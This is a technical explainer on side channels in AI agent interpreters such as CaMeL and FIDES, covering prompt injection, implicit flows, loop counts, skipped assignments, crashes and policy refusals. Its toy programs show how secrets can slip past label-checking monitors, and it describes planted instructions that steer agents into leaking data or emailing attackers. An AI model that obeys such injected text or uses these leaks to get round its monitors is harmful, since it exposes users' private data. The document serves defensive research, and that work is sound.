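# Side channels through exceptions, error messages and iteration counts in agent interpreters

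## What is an agent interpreter, and what is a side channel in one?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as functions that send email, read files or fetch web pages. Some agents write a short program for the whole task and hand it to an agent interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, makes the tool calls and enforces a security policy. The policy applies to values, and covers where each one came from and where it may go. A side channel lets information get past the policy without travelling in any value. For example, whether a program crashes, how many times a loop runs and when the program finishes can all depend on a secret, even when no tool call contains the secret.

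### Prompt injection and the dual-LLM pattern

Agent interpreters exist because of prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and no known method makes it reliably follow the instructions while ignoring orders in the material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants it in a webpage, email or document that the agent reads during another task. Interpreters defend against the indirect kind, such as an incoming email that tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Newer models resist injection better, but unevenly. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 injected tasks against each of five undefended models, using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo,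 a standard prompt-injection benchmark. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A planning model (the "privileged LLM" of the papers) takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

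Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The planning model orders a fetch and asks for the result under the name `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and keeps the text to itself. The planning model then orders a summary of `$VAR1`; the controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the planning model that the summary is ready. Finally the planning model orders the controller to display `$VAR2`. It has handled two names and no email. (Strictly speaking, one fact about the email did get through, namely that summarising it worked.)

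Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, and the controller checks that the answer is one of them, the planning model may see the category.

The pattern protects the choice of steps but not the data used in them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers showed this with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extraction, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so that the document goes to the attacker even though every step runs as planned.

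### One program, line by line

CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which the DeepMind researchers published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking each value with labels called "capabilities". The planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and evaluates the tree node by node, so it can attach a label to every result. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents an extension of CaMeL, describes the label as a record of a value's Sources (where it came from) and its Readers (who may see it). A policy is a Python function that the interpreter calls just before a tool runs. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

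Most of what follows needs only two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) use in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. These give four possible labels: neither, U, S, or both. CaMeL's Sources roughly correspond to U, and its Readers to S. When a line of code computes a new value from old ones, the new value gets every mark that any of them had.

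Here is a shortened version of a program that Willison uses, for the request "find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting":

```
mail = get_last_email()
addr = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to=addr, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

| Line | Value | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mail` | U and S | A stranger may have written it, and the mailbox is private |
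| 2 | `"Find Bob's address"` | neither | The planning model wrote it |
| 2 | `addr` | U and S | The quarantined model computed it from `mail` |
| 3 | `"Reminder: we meet tomorrow"` | neither | The planning model wrote it |

At line 3, the interpreter calls the policy for `send_email` before sending the email. In Willison's example, the rule requires a trusted recipient. `addr` carries U, so its label alone does not satisfy the rule. If the user's own settings already list the address as trusted, the email goes out; if not, the system can ask the user to approve it. A second rule might forbid mailing private data to anyone without permission to read it. The message body would pass that rule because it is a constant.

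So a harmless program may still end in a question to the user, which is a drawback of the method. The interpreter checks only where data came from, so it cannot distinguish Bob's real address from one that an attacker slipped into the mail.

The same example also shows the limits of the protection. The policy runs only when the program calls a tool, and it checks only the arguments and their labels. It does not check whether the call happened, how many calls came before it, or what error stopped the program.

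### Explicit and implicit flows

A toy agent holds a secret whole number `n` between 0 and 15, and it may fetch a public page. The number is marked S. The policy for `fetch` rejects any argument with that mark, because whoever runs the website can read the request.

An explicit flow passes information by copying a value or computing with it:

```
page = "news-" + str(n)
fetch(page)
```

`page` inherits S from `n`, and the interpreter refuses the fetch. Labels handle this case well, however long the computation gets.

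An implicit flow passes information through which branch, loop or action a value causes to run:

```
if n >= 8:
    fetch("news")
```

The argument `"news"` is a constant with no marks, so a policy that checks only arguments allows the call. But the website's log will show a request only if `n` is 8 or more. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a simpler example, in which a conditional sets a public variable to 0 if the secret is even and to 1 if it is odd. Neither assignment uses the secret, but the conditional copies the secret's last bit into the public variable.

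The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which is a label for the current position in the program instead of for a value. It collects the marks of all the conditions that decided that the present line runs:

```
if n >= 8: size = "big"
fetch("news")
```

While the assignment in the first line runs, the program-counter label contains S, so `size` gets the mark S although `"big"` is a constant. The fetch in the second line runs whatever `n` is, so its running reveals nothing about `n`. The program-counter label has therefore returned to "neither", and the interpreter allows the call. In the earlier program, where the fetch was inside the `if`, the interpreter would block it under the same rules. CaMeL tracks conditions this way in a stricter mode. Garby and colleagues describe an email that it refuses to send because the line that sends it is inside a conditional on the user's bank balance.

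(Dropping the label back is less innocent than it looks when the interpreter follows only the branch that actually runs. That problem belongs with the details of branches and loops.)

What would it mean for a program to have no such leaks at all? The standard answer is noninterference: changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an observer without access to them can see. Smith's definition compares two runs. Take two starting memories μ and ν that agree on every public variable, and write this as μ ∼ ν. Run the program on each, and call the final memories μ′ and ν′. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all such pairs,

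μ ∼ ν implies μ′ ∼ ν′, provided that both runs terminate successfully.

For the toy agent the requests that reach the website count as public too. This program then passes:

```
m = n * n
fetch("news")
```

When `n` changes from 3 to 12, `m` changes from 9 to 144, but the website receives the same single request. The program with the fetch inside the `if` fails this test because it sends no request when `n` is 3 and one when `n` is 12.

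The definition compares pairs of runs, which matters for interpreters. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of some three decades of work, points out that confidentiality is a property of all the paths a program could take, whereas a run-time monitor observes only the path being executed. An agent interpreter is such a monitor, and several of the leaks in these systems result from this limitation.

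The other feature is the proviso at the end, which limits the definition to cases where both runs terminate. A loop that runs forever unless the secret is zero satisfies the definition, because if both runs terminate, the secret was zero in both. But an observer who can tell a finished program from a hung one still learns whether the secret is zero. Guarantees with this proviso are called termination-insensitive because they ignore what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. The proviso also excludes runs that crash. Crashes are probably the greater worry in an agent interpreter, because CaMeL's restricted Python, as Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, leaves out arbitrary `while` loops, but almost any line can raise an error.

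### Who observes what

Whether a program satisfies noninterference depends on who is observing it. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a smart card, which draws its power from the terminal it is inserted into. A hostile terminal can measure the card's power consumption, so a program that is secure in theory can leak secrets when it runs on the card. Three observers matter for an agent interpreter.

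One observer is the planning model, which is supposed never to read untrusted data. When a program fails, a retry loop reports the failure to the planning model and asks for a new program. That report may depend on secret or untrusted values, and whatever the planning model learns from it can shape the next program. Willison notes, as a side benefit of CaMeL, that a user could keep private data on a local quarantined model and rent the planning model from a cloud provider, who would never see the tool outputs. An error message containing a fragment of those outputs would undo that benefit, because the provider receives everything the planning model reads.

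Another observer is an outsider who sees tool calls or web requests, such as the recipient of an email or the operator of a website. Willison noted in a 2023 post that if an agent displays an image whose web address contains private data, loading the image delivers the data without a click from the user. He therefore wanted agents to show links and images only from approved sites that would not pass data on through their logs or through the referral headers that browsers send. An implicit flow can leak information even when the address is constant and the site is approved, as long as the attacker can find out whether the request came.

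The remaining observer is whoever reads the final answer or the logs. Often that is the user, and nothing leaks because the user has a right to the secret. But agents also post answers to shared channels, and support staff and auditors read logs. A log may well record refused calls, error texts and step counts, which value labels do not cover.

The same program can be safe against one of these observers and unsafe against another. If `n` determines whether the agent fetches the page, the website's operator learns something about `n`, but the planning model gets no information about it unless it receives a report of the outcome. If `n` determines whether the program crashes on its last line, the planning model may get that information from the error report, but the website's log is the same either way.

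### Leaking and steering

All the examples with `n` are cases of leaking, where secret data reaches an observer who should not have it. In steering, untrusted data enters the agent and changes what it does. This can happen without any secret being leaked.

```
if "urgent" in mail: fetch("news")
else: fetch("weather")
```

The author of the email chooses which page the agent fetches. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and note that untrusted data can choose among paths already in the plan but cannot add a new one. The email's author can get the agent to fetch the weather instead of the news, but not to delete a file, because no line of the program does that. How much protection this limit gives depends on the paths. An attacker can gain a lot by steering a plan that pays an invoice on one branch and queries it on the other.

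Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that integrity, the protection of data against improper influence, is the dual of confidentiality. If "untrusted" replaces "secret" in the definition of noninterference, the definition requires that changing the untrusted inputs change nothing the agent treats as trusted. Program-counter labels also carry over, so a line under an `if` that tests `mail` runs with the mark U. The symmetry is imperfect in practice because agents often have to act on untrusted data. For example, a user who asks for a reply to an email wants the email to affect the reply. Interpreters therefore need some form of endorsement, an explicit step that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Willison's exception for fixed categories was an early, informal version of endorsement.

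### Covert channels, and how to count what they carry

The idea is half a century older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, and asked how the computer system could stop the program from passing that data to its owner. Blocking forbidden files and messages is not enough, because the program might encode the data in the bill it sends for its services. It might also signal one bit at a time by holding a file open or leaving it closed, since another program can test whether the file is locked. Or it might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, slowing the machine in a pattern that another program can time. Lampson used the term covert channels for those "not intended for information transfer at all", and gave the program's effect on system load as his example.

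Later authors widened the term "covert channel". Sabelfeld and Myers, for example, include implicit flows, termination and timing, and error messages would surely fit too. Security writers often use "covert channel" for deliberate signalling and "side channel" for an unintended leak. This distinction is less clear in agent interpreters, because a planning model may write a leaky `if` by accident and an attacker who controls some of the data may then exploit it deliberately. A defence should therefore focus on the event and who can observe it.

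Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also saw that closing the known ones could be inefficient, since the system might have to slow programs down or generate unnecessary disk activity to hide the real pattern. A customer who could tolerate some leakage could use the more efficient option of limiting how much each channel can carry.

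Such a bound is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The toy secret has 16 possible values, so it contains log₂ 16 = 4 bits if all values are equally likely. An outsider who sees whether the agent fetched the page under `if n >= 8` gains one bit, which leaves eight of the 16 candidates. Three more well-chosen tests cut the candidates to four, then two, then one.

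Badly chosen tests reveal less on average. Under `if n == 7`, a request reveals all four bits of the secret, but this happens only one time in sixteen. In the other fifteen cases, the observer rules out one candidate and gains about 0.09 bits. The average is about 0.34 bits per run. Because the average can be low even when the worst case reveals the whole secret, it helps to know which one a published figure measures.

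More generally, if an observer can tell apart *k* outcomes of a run, the run reveals at most log₂ *k* bits. A choice among four pages can carry two bits, and a choice among sixteen can carry the entire number. Garby and colleagues use the same count to bound how much an attacker can steer the result. If the quarantined model sorts the attacker's email into one of *n* fixed tags, the attacker has at most log₂ *n* bits of influence. These bounds apply to a single run. If an agent runs again after every failure, even one bit per attempt can add up to the whole secret.

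## How can a branch or a loop count reveal a value that no tool call contains?

The toy agent still holds a secret whole number `n` between 0 and 15 and may fetch a public page. This program fetches the page once per unit of the secret:

```
for i in range(n):
    fetch("news")
```

Every call has the same constant argument, so a policy that checks only arguments allows all of them. If `n` is 11, the website's log shows eleven requests, and the site's owner can count them to learn `n`. A single run reveals all four bits of the secret, whereas the fetch under `if n >= 8` revealed only one.

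Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe almost the same program and call it a loop-counting attack. The word "attack" suggests that somebody wrote the loop on purpose, but an ordinary plan can do the same thing by accident:

```
for payment in foreign_payments:
    rates = fetch("exchange-rates")
    total = total + convert(payment, rates)
```

A planning model might well write this when a user asks for the sum of some private payments in euros. It is wasteful, since one fetch would do, but nothing about it looks hostile. The site that publishes the exchange rates learns how many foreign payments the user made. (If a stranger can add items to the list, the stranger can also multiply the agent's actions, which is a form of steering.)

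The site's owner can read the leak only if they can tell the agent's requests apart from everyone else's, which is harder on a busy page. Loop counts are also a slow way to send a secret. A secret with a million equally likely values contains about 20 bits, and a loop might need a million requests to send it. A program that instead chooses between two pages 20 times, once for each binary digit of the secret, needs only 20 requests.

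### What CaMeL follows in its two modes

In NORMAL mode, CaMeL's interpreter follows only data dependencies, so a variable depends on another only if the program computed it from that variable. In STRICT mode, everything the program assigns inside an `if` or `for` block also depends on the block's condition or on the iterable it loops over. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared graphics processors, CaMeL's designers analysed three indirect leaks: a web request inside a conditional, an exception that changes what the agent visibly does next, and a timing example that needs a clock. STRICT mode is meant to address the first two. For the third, the designers rely on the interpreter not offering a clock.

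NORMAL mode misses more than the bare count of requests. It can lose track of the secret number itself:

```
count = 0
for i in range(n):
    count = count + 1
fetch("news-" + str(count))
```

The loop variable `i` comes from `range(n)` and inherits S, but the program never uses `i`. The program computes `count` from the constants 0 and 1, so `count` has no marks in NORMAL mode, although it equals `n` by the end of the loop. The site's owner can then read the secret from a single request for `news-11`, without counting requests.

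In STRICT mode, the policy refuses the fetch for fifteen of the sixteen possible values of `n`. When `n` is between 1 and 15, the assignment inside the loop runs at least once, and `count` gets the mark S from the iterable. When `n` is 0, the loop body never runs, so `count` keeps its original label and the request for `news-0` goes out. This assumes that the interpreter changes labels only on assignments it executes, which is how Garby and colleagues describe CaMeL's treatment of branches. The website therefore receives a request only if `n` is 0, which reveals about 0.34 bits of information about `n` on average.

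(Garby and colleagues also found lapses in the tracking of explicit flows, where no branch is involved. Inserting an untrusted value into a string literal, for instance, made it trusted. That is an ordinary bug and somebody can fix it. The trouble with `news-0` goes deeper, because the interpreter is following its rules correctly.)

### The branch that a run skips

Garby and colleagues use an account balance to show how much can get through this gap. With a threshold of 1,000, the program looks like this:

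```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=stranger, body="hello")
```

The balance is marked S, and the policy forbids any email to a stranger if its arguments or the conditions around the call depend on data marked S. The interpreter is in STRICT mode. The table shows `tmp` and `rich` in one run with a high balance and one with a low balance.

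| Line | `tmp`, balance 5,000 | `rich`, balance 5,000 | `tmp`, balance 200 | `rich`, balance 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rich = True` | not yet set | True, no mark | not yet set | True, no mark |
| `tmp = True` | True, no mark | True, no mark | True, no mark | True, no mark |
| `if balance > 1000: tmp = False` | **False, S** | True, no mark | True, no mark | True, no mark |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | False, S | True, no mark | True, no mark | **False, no mark** |
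| `if rich: send_email(...)` | email goes out | | no email | |

In both runs `rich` ends up public, and its value reveals whether the balance exceeds 1,000. The arguments are constant and the condition is unmarked, so the policy gives no grounds for blocking the email.

Labelling fails at a different point in each run. With the low balance, `tmp` keeps its old value and label, but that label is wrong because whether `tmp` changes depends on the balance. With the high balance, the interpreter labels `tmp` correctly, but the label does not spread to `rich` because `tmp` is false and the run skips the assignment to `rich`. A monitor that watches only one run cannot label an assignment that the run skips.

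The counting program leaked by making a request in one case and not in the others. The balance program is worse, because it ends with an unmarked copy of a secret fact and can use it anywhere, such as in a web address. In the toy agent, repeating the pattern four times, once for each binary digit of `n`, would produce an unmarked copy of all of `n`. STRICT mode would then allow the fetch of `news-11`.

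Would a planning model ever write such a thing? The full trick with two variables is unlikely to appear by accident. Half of it is a common idiom, though:

```
all_paid = True
for invoice in invoices:
    if invoice.overdue: all_paid = False
if all_paid: post("#general", "Invoices are up to date")
```

Suppose the invoices are secret from most people in the channel. If one is overdue, `all_paid` becomes false and gets the mark S, and the program posts nothing. If none is overdue, `all_paid` stays true and unmarked, so the program posts the message. The policy blocks nothing in either case, and everyone in the channel can tell whether the invoices are paid.

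The problem is much older than agents. Garby and colleagues trace their program to Fenton, who described the leak in 1974, and to Denning, who rewrote it as conventional imperative code in 1976, and they add that others rediscovered it decades later. It is still a standard test. *Wanilla* (2025), an analysis of WebAssembly (a low-level code format that browsers can run), uses nearly the same pair of conditionals. It notes that raising the label of every *updated* memory location is not enough when later code runs only if a location was *not* updated.

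A checker that analyzes both branches before the program starts can detect the assignment that a run would skip. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) contrasts CaMeL's run-time tracking of data with its own static tracking of code.

Systems built on CaMeL's interpreter probably have the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues extend it for agents that call other agents and add two rules. The instruction that a parent agent gives its child must not depend on tool output, and labels must be preserved when data passes between agents. Neither rule covers skipped assignments. Their system also permits branch steering between agents, in which a tool's result decides which of two fixed instructions the parent sends its child. No untrusted text reaches the child's planning model, but the choice of instruction can still reveal one bit about the tool's result to that model.

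### Stopping the program before the label changes

The balance program works because the label of `tmp` itself depends on the secret: S when the balance is high, no mark when it is low. Austin and Flanagan's repair, from 2009, keeps labels from varying in this way. Garby and colleagues call it the no-high-upgrade discipline. Write ℓ(x) for the label that a variable x has before an assignment, and pc for the program-counter label at that line. The assignment may proceed only if

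pc ⊑ ℓ(x),

where ⊑ means that every mark on the left also appears on the right. If the condition fails, the interpreter stops the program. In other words, a program may not change a public variable under a secret condition. It may change a variable that already has the mark S, since that changes no label.

With a balance of 5,000, the balance program now stops at `tmp = False`, because pc contains S and ℓ(tmp) does not. With a balance of 200, it runs to the end, but `rich` is false. The stranger receives no email in either case.

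Garby and colleagues built the rule into LLMbda, their small language for agents, where it protects conversations with a language model. A conversation can serve as memory, because a program can tell the model something and ask for it later. In one example, the program tells the model to remember that x is false, then tells it to set x to true only if a secret is true, and finally asks for the value of x. When the secret is true, the interpreter blocks the second message, because the program-counter label contains S while the conversation has no marks. Marking the conversation S at that point would work for this run, but if the secret were false, the program would never send the message and the conversation would remain public.

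The stop itself still carries information. Whoever can tell a stopped program from a finished one learns whether the balance was high. Garby and colleagues put the leak in their conversation example at up to one bit, and point out that CaMeL's version of the leak is worse because a program can repeat it freely. One bit is the right figure for an observer who sees only whether the program finished. An observer who sees requests as they happen can learn more:

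```
for k in range(16):
    flag = False
    if n == k: flag = True
    fetch("news")
```

The loop's bound is the constant 16, so the loop itself has no marks. On each pass where `k` differs from `n`, the program skips the assignment and fetches the page under a public program-counter label. When `k` reaches `n`, the program tries to change the public variable `flag` under a secret condition, and the interpreter stops it. If `n` is 11, the program has made eleven requests by then, one on each pass from 0 to 10. The loop count therefore still leaks all four bits of `n`, despite the rule. Termination-insensitive noninterference does not rule out this leak either, because the program never finishes, whatever `n` is.

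Honest programs pay for the rule too. Here is one that leaks nothing:

```
greeting = "Good morning"
if balance > 1000: greeting = "Good morning, and well done"
show_user(greeting)
```

The rule stops the program whenever the balance is high, even though the user may see their own balance. This happens because the rule applies at the moment of the assignment, before the interpreter can determine that `greeting` will go only to the user. The failure is awkward in an agent because it depends on the data, so a plan that worked before payday can stop afterward. It can also happen halfway through a task, when the agent has already sent some of its emails.

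There are ways round it. The program can give `greeting` the mark S at the start, so that the later assignment changes no label. LLMbda lets a program add a label to any value for this sort of purpose. Or the program can avoid the assignment altogether:

```
greeting = "Good morning, and well done" if balance > 1000 else "Good morning"
```

Whichever way the test goes, this line assigns to `greeting` under a public program-counter label, and the new value gets S from the condition. LLMbda's conditionals likewise return a value instead of overwriting a variable, and a program can overwrite only the conversation. So the rule interferes less in LLMbda than it would in CaMeL's Python, where reassigning variables is routine. Garby and colleagues tested an agent with all of LLMbda's protections switched on, but they did not measure separately how many legitimate plans this rule stops. For a Python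 interpreter the number could be large, since the flag idiom breaks the rule every time the flag changes under a secret condition.

### Leaving branches out of the guarantee

Another response is to guarantee only explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that takes this approach. Its model proposes one tool call at a time instead of giving an interpreter a complete program. Software around the model labels messages and results, and checks each call against a policy before making it.

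Roughly, explicit secrecy treats a run as a fixed list of steps, with every condition already decided and every loop unrolled, and checks whether any step passes a secret to an outside observer. The fetch of `"news-" + str(n)` fails this test because the step itself uses `n`. The fetch under `if n >= 8` passes because a run that makes the request consists of a fetch with a constant argument. The loop-count program also passes, since with `n` at 11 the list is eleven identical fetches. The program that computes `count` passes too, because it starts at 0 and adds 1 eleven times without using the secret in the arithmetic. CaMeL's NORMAL mode lets through the same kind of flow.

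Costa and colleagues argue that label tracking at run time can enforce explicit secrecy and rules that forbid certain calls outright, and that together these are enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Garby and colleagues count FIDES among the systems that relax their guarantees to stay usable.

A model that has read one secret may use it in every later decision. If the system counted all those decisions as depending on the secret, every later call would carry S, including calls the model would have made anyway, and a strict policy would refuse any that an outsider could observe. FIDES already manages a version of this problem by keeping some tool results in variables that the model cannot read. Reading them would change the label of the whole conversation and so restrict the model's later calls.

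The argument from practical attacks has some force, because an attacker who plants an instruction in an email usually wants a document or a password, and sending one through a count of requests is laborious. The planted text must also enter the model's conversation first, bringing the mark U with it, and the policy can then refuse consequential actions. That helps only if the policy treats fetching a public page as consequential. Costa and colleagues' threat model gives a reason to do so, since it assumes that attackers can observe the effects of some tool calls and mentions that a web search may update a site's analytics. The owner of the news page can observe such effects by counting requests, and explicit secrecy does not cover what he learns.

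FIDES also has an optional exception that lets values from a small set, such as yes or no, pass a policy because each can carry so little information. That limit holds for one value, but four yes-or-no values are enough to reveal the toy secret, and a loop can produce any number of them. Garby and colleagues note that the evaluation of FIDES leaves this exception switched off. They object that when a value gets through, nobody can tell from the run whether it was the harmless case the designers intended or a leak.

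*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) weakens noninterference in a different way. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by injection, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart in the reference agent. Disclosures made by the plan itself therefore do not count against the agent. For example, the loop that fetches a page `n` times is acceptable because the reference agent runs the same loop and reveals the same number. This is a sensible way to define what an injection adds, but it does not help a user whose planning model wrote the loop by mistake.

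The standard does catch leaks through a branch when an injection causes them. In the dual-LLM pattern, Dongol lets the attacker choose the quarantined model's answer, and the answer may depend on everything the query contains. Consider a plan that puts too much into the query:

```
answer = ask_quarantined("Is this a meeting request?", mail, n)
if answer == "yes": send(sender, "1")
else: send(sender, "0")
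```

An honest answer depends only on the email, so the reply does not depend on `n`. But a planted instruction can make the quarantined model answer "yes" exactly when `n` is 8 or more. The sender then receives one bit of the secret, which the reference agent would not have revealed. The plan therefore fails Dongol's definition under any monitor that allows both replies, including one that inspects only the labels of the arguments. With a program-counter label, the interpreter would block both replies, since the condition depends on a value computed from `n`. The planning model can also prevent the leak by leaving `n` out of the query.

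Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove or refute relative security for 25 small example agents, some of which use CaMeL-style labels. The strength of each verdict depends on what the attacker can observe. His weakest attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's calls, but the definition compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next. An agent can therefore be proved secure against this attacker and still reveal a secret to anyone who counts its calls.

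### Caps, batching and confirmation

In a short technical paper, Tallam and Miller propose restricting the loop itself. They report no tests of their remedies, so the assessment that follows is theoretical.

They would switch on STRICT evaluation automatically for any loop whose bound depends on a secret. While it is on, the interpreter would block calls that change something, or ask the user to confirm them. This leaves a gap in the protection for their own example, which fetches a page repeatedly. A fetch looks like a read, and the paper elsewhere gives read-only actions on public data the lightest checks. To stop the loop-count leak, the interpreter has to treat every call that an outsider can observe as a possible message, even if it changes nothing.

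Another proposal is to reject such loops or cap their length. If the interpreter decides by the label alone, it always rejects the loop, because the bound is marked S whatever `n` is. The rejection therefore reveals nothing about `n`, but the agent can never do the task this way. A cap allows some of the work but leaks some of the secret. If the toy loop stops after three fetches, the website can see zero, one, two or three requests, and three means "three or more". Four outcomes carry at most two bits, and with all 16 values equally likely the average is about 0.99 bits per run. But if `n` is 0, 1 or 2, the requests still reveal it exactly. The loop also stops too early for every `n` above 3, which is three quarters of the possible values. If the cap instead works by rejecting only loops that are too long, the decision to reject also depends on the secret.

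Batching combines repeated calls into one. It works well for the program that converts payments, since a single request for the exchange rates serves any number of payments and also saves time. The count stays hidden only if the request looks the same for any number of payments. If the program skips the request when there are no payments, the presence or absence of a request still reveals to the site whether there were any. If the program asks for a different page for each item, the combined request grows with the list, and its length reveals the count. Some calls cannot be merged at all, such as emails to different people.

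The remaining option is to ask the user for confirmation. Users will tend to say yes to "Fetch the news page?", and someone who says yes eleven times has approved the leak. To make an informed choice, they would need to be told that the number of requests depends on private data and that the site's owner can count them. Tallam and Miller themselves warn that people who see too many security questions start to approve them without reading, and a loop that asks on every pass can quickly create that habit.

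## What does a failure reveal, and how much more when the agent retries?

Suppose that the toy agent's secret number `n` is the user's desk number. Desks 0 to 7 are on the first floor of an office and desks 8 to 15 on the second. The planning model has assumed that the desk is on the first floor:

```
first_floor = ["A", "B", "C", "D", "E", "F", "G", "H"]
desk = first_floor[n]
fetch("floor-plan")
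```

If `n` is 7 or less, the lookup succeeds and the program fetches the floor plan. If `n` is greater than 7, the list has no such entry, so Python raises an error and the program stops before the fetch. The website's owner learns one bit about `n` from whether the request arrives. Tallam and Miller describe the general case, in which an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per execution.

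The program has no `if` and no loop, but a line that can fail acts as a conditional, because the rest of the program runs only if the line succeeds. CaMeL's STRICT mode is meant to cover exceptions too, but a rule about `if` and `for` blocks does not cover the lookup. To close the leak to the website, the interpreter would have to add S to the program-counter label after the lookup, even when the lookup succeeds, and keep it there until the program ends. It would then refuse the fetch for every `n`. But almost any line that handles secret data can fail, so most programs could then make no public call after touching their first secret.

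Four runs are enough to find `n`, if someone can change the length of the list each time. Here is the search when `n` is 11:

| Run | Entries in the list | Program fails if | Request arrives? | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | `n` > 7 | no | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 12 | `n` > 11 | yes | 8 to 11 |
| 3 | 10 | `n` > 9 | no | 10 and 11 |
| 4 | 11 | `n` > 10 | no | 11 |

The search works only if the desk number stays the same between runs and whoever picks the next list knows how the previous run ended.

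### Policy refusals as signals

A program can also stop because the policy refuses a call, and the refusal can depend on the secret too. In STRICT mode, this happens here:

```
page = "news"
if n > 7: page = "weather"
fetch(page)
```

As in the counting program that let `news-0` through, the label changes only if the assignment runs, so the interpreter refuses the fetch only if `n` is greater than 7. The website never receives a value that the interpreter has marked secret, so the policy is satisfied. But its owner still learns exactly what the failed lookup revealed, and so does the planning model if it receives a report of the refusal.

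Refusals can reveal information in ordinary office work. If a user asks the agent to send Bob the newest file in a folder, and the policy allows this only if Bob is among the file's Readers, a refusal reveals that Bob has no access to that file. CaMeL's policies return a reason with each denial, and a carelessly written reason could also list the people who do have access.

A refusal reveals nothing if it would happen whatever the secret is, as with `fetch("news-" + str(n))`. To test for a leak, a designer can check whether a different secret would have led to a different decision.

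In LLMbda, the language of Garby and colleagues, a program can assert that a value's label is acceptable, and a failed assertion stops the program with a runtime error. An observer who sees only that the program stopped cannot tell a refusal from a crash. Garby and colleagues do not consider a single bit leaked this way alarming, since most information-flow systems, including their own, tolerate leaking at least one bit per run.

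### How one crash can reveal a whole number

The loop that the no-high-upgrade rule stopped partway revealed all of `n` through the requests it had already made. An ordinary crash can do the same:

```
for k in range(16):
    fetch("news")
    x = 1 / (n - k)
```

When `k` reaches `n`, the last line divides by zero and the program crashes. If `n` is 11, the website has received twelve requests by then, one for each `k` from 0 to 11, and its owner can subtract one to get `n`. The no-high-upgrade rule does not prevent this leak, because the program has no secret condition for it to check.

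*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) analyses programs of this kind. Its main example counts upward, prints each number on a public channel, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret. A variant overflows the stack and crashes instead. The paper gives versions for Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Ada, three languages with tools that check information flow. These tools reject public outputs and assignments inside a branch that depends on a secret, but they accept this program because the branch that hangs contains neither.

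Researchers had often defended termination-insensitive guarantees by saying that they give away at most one bit per run. Askarov and colleagues showed that this holds only if the attacker sees nothing until the program has finished. They therefore proposed a definition for programs that produce output along the way. Write K(o) for the set of secrets that could have led to the outputs o seen so far. A program satisfies the definition if, whenever o is followed by another output ℓ,

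K(oℓ) = ⋃ K(oℓ′),

where the union covers every output ℓ′ that could have come next. In words, the attacker may learn something from the fact that another output appeared, but nothing from its content.

The crashing loop passes this test. Each request rules out only one value of `n`, and the exact value is known once the requests stop. After twelve requests, for example, `n` must be between 11 and 15. A thirteenth request would rule out 11, so if none comes, `n` is 11.

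The same definition limits how fast a program can leak. At each step, a deterministic program can only produce one particular output or fail. An attacker who watches for at most *t* outputs can therefore see at most *t* + 1 different output sequences. A secret of *N* bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so identifying every one of them reliably requires *t* ≥ 2ᴺ − 1, a minimum that roughly doubles with each extra bit. If all the values are equally likely, watching *t* outputs raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/2ᴺ to at most (*t* + 1)/2ᴺ. For a random 128-bit key, that chance is at most about 3 in 10²⁷ after a trillion outputs.

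Askarov and colleagues measured the leak with a FlowCaml program on a 3 GHz machine. For speed, the program wrote numbers to shared memory instead of printing them, and a second process watched for them to stop changing. The program leaked a 32-bit integer in under six seconds. At that rate, they estimated, a credit card number with 15 significant digits (about 50 bits) would take roughly 18.5 days, and a 128-bit key would take too long to leak.

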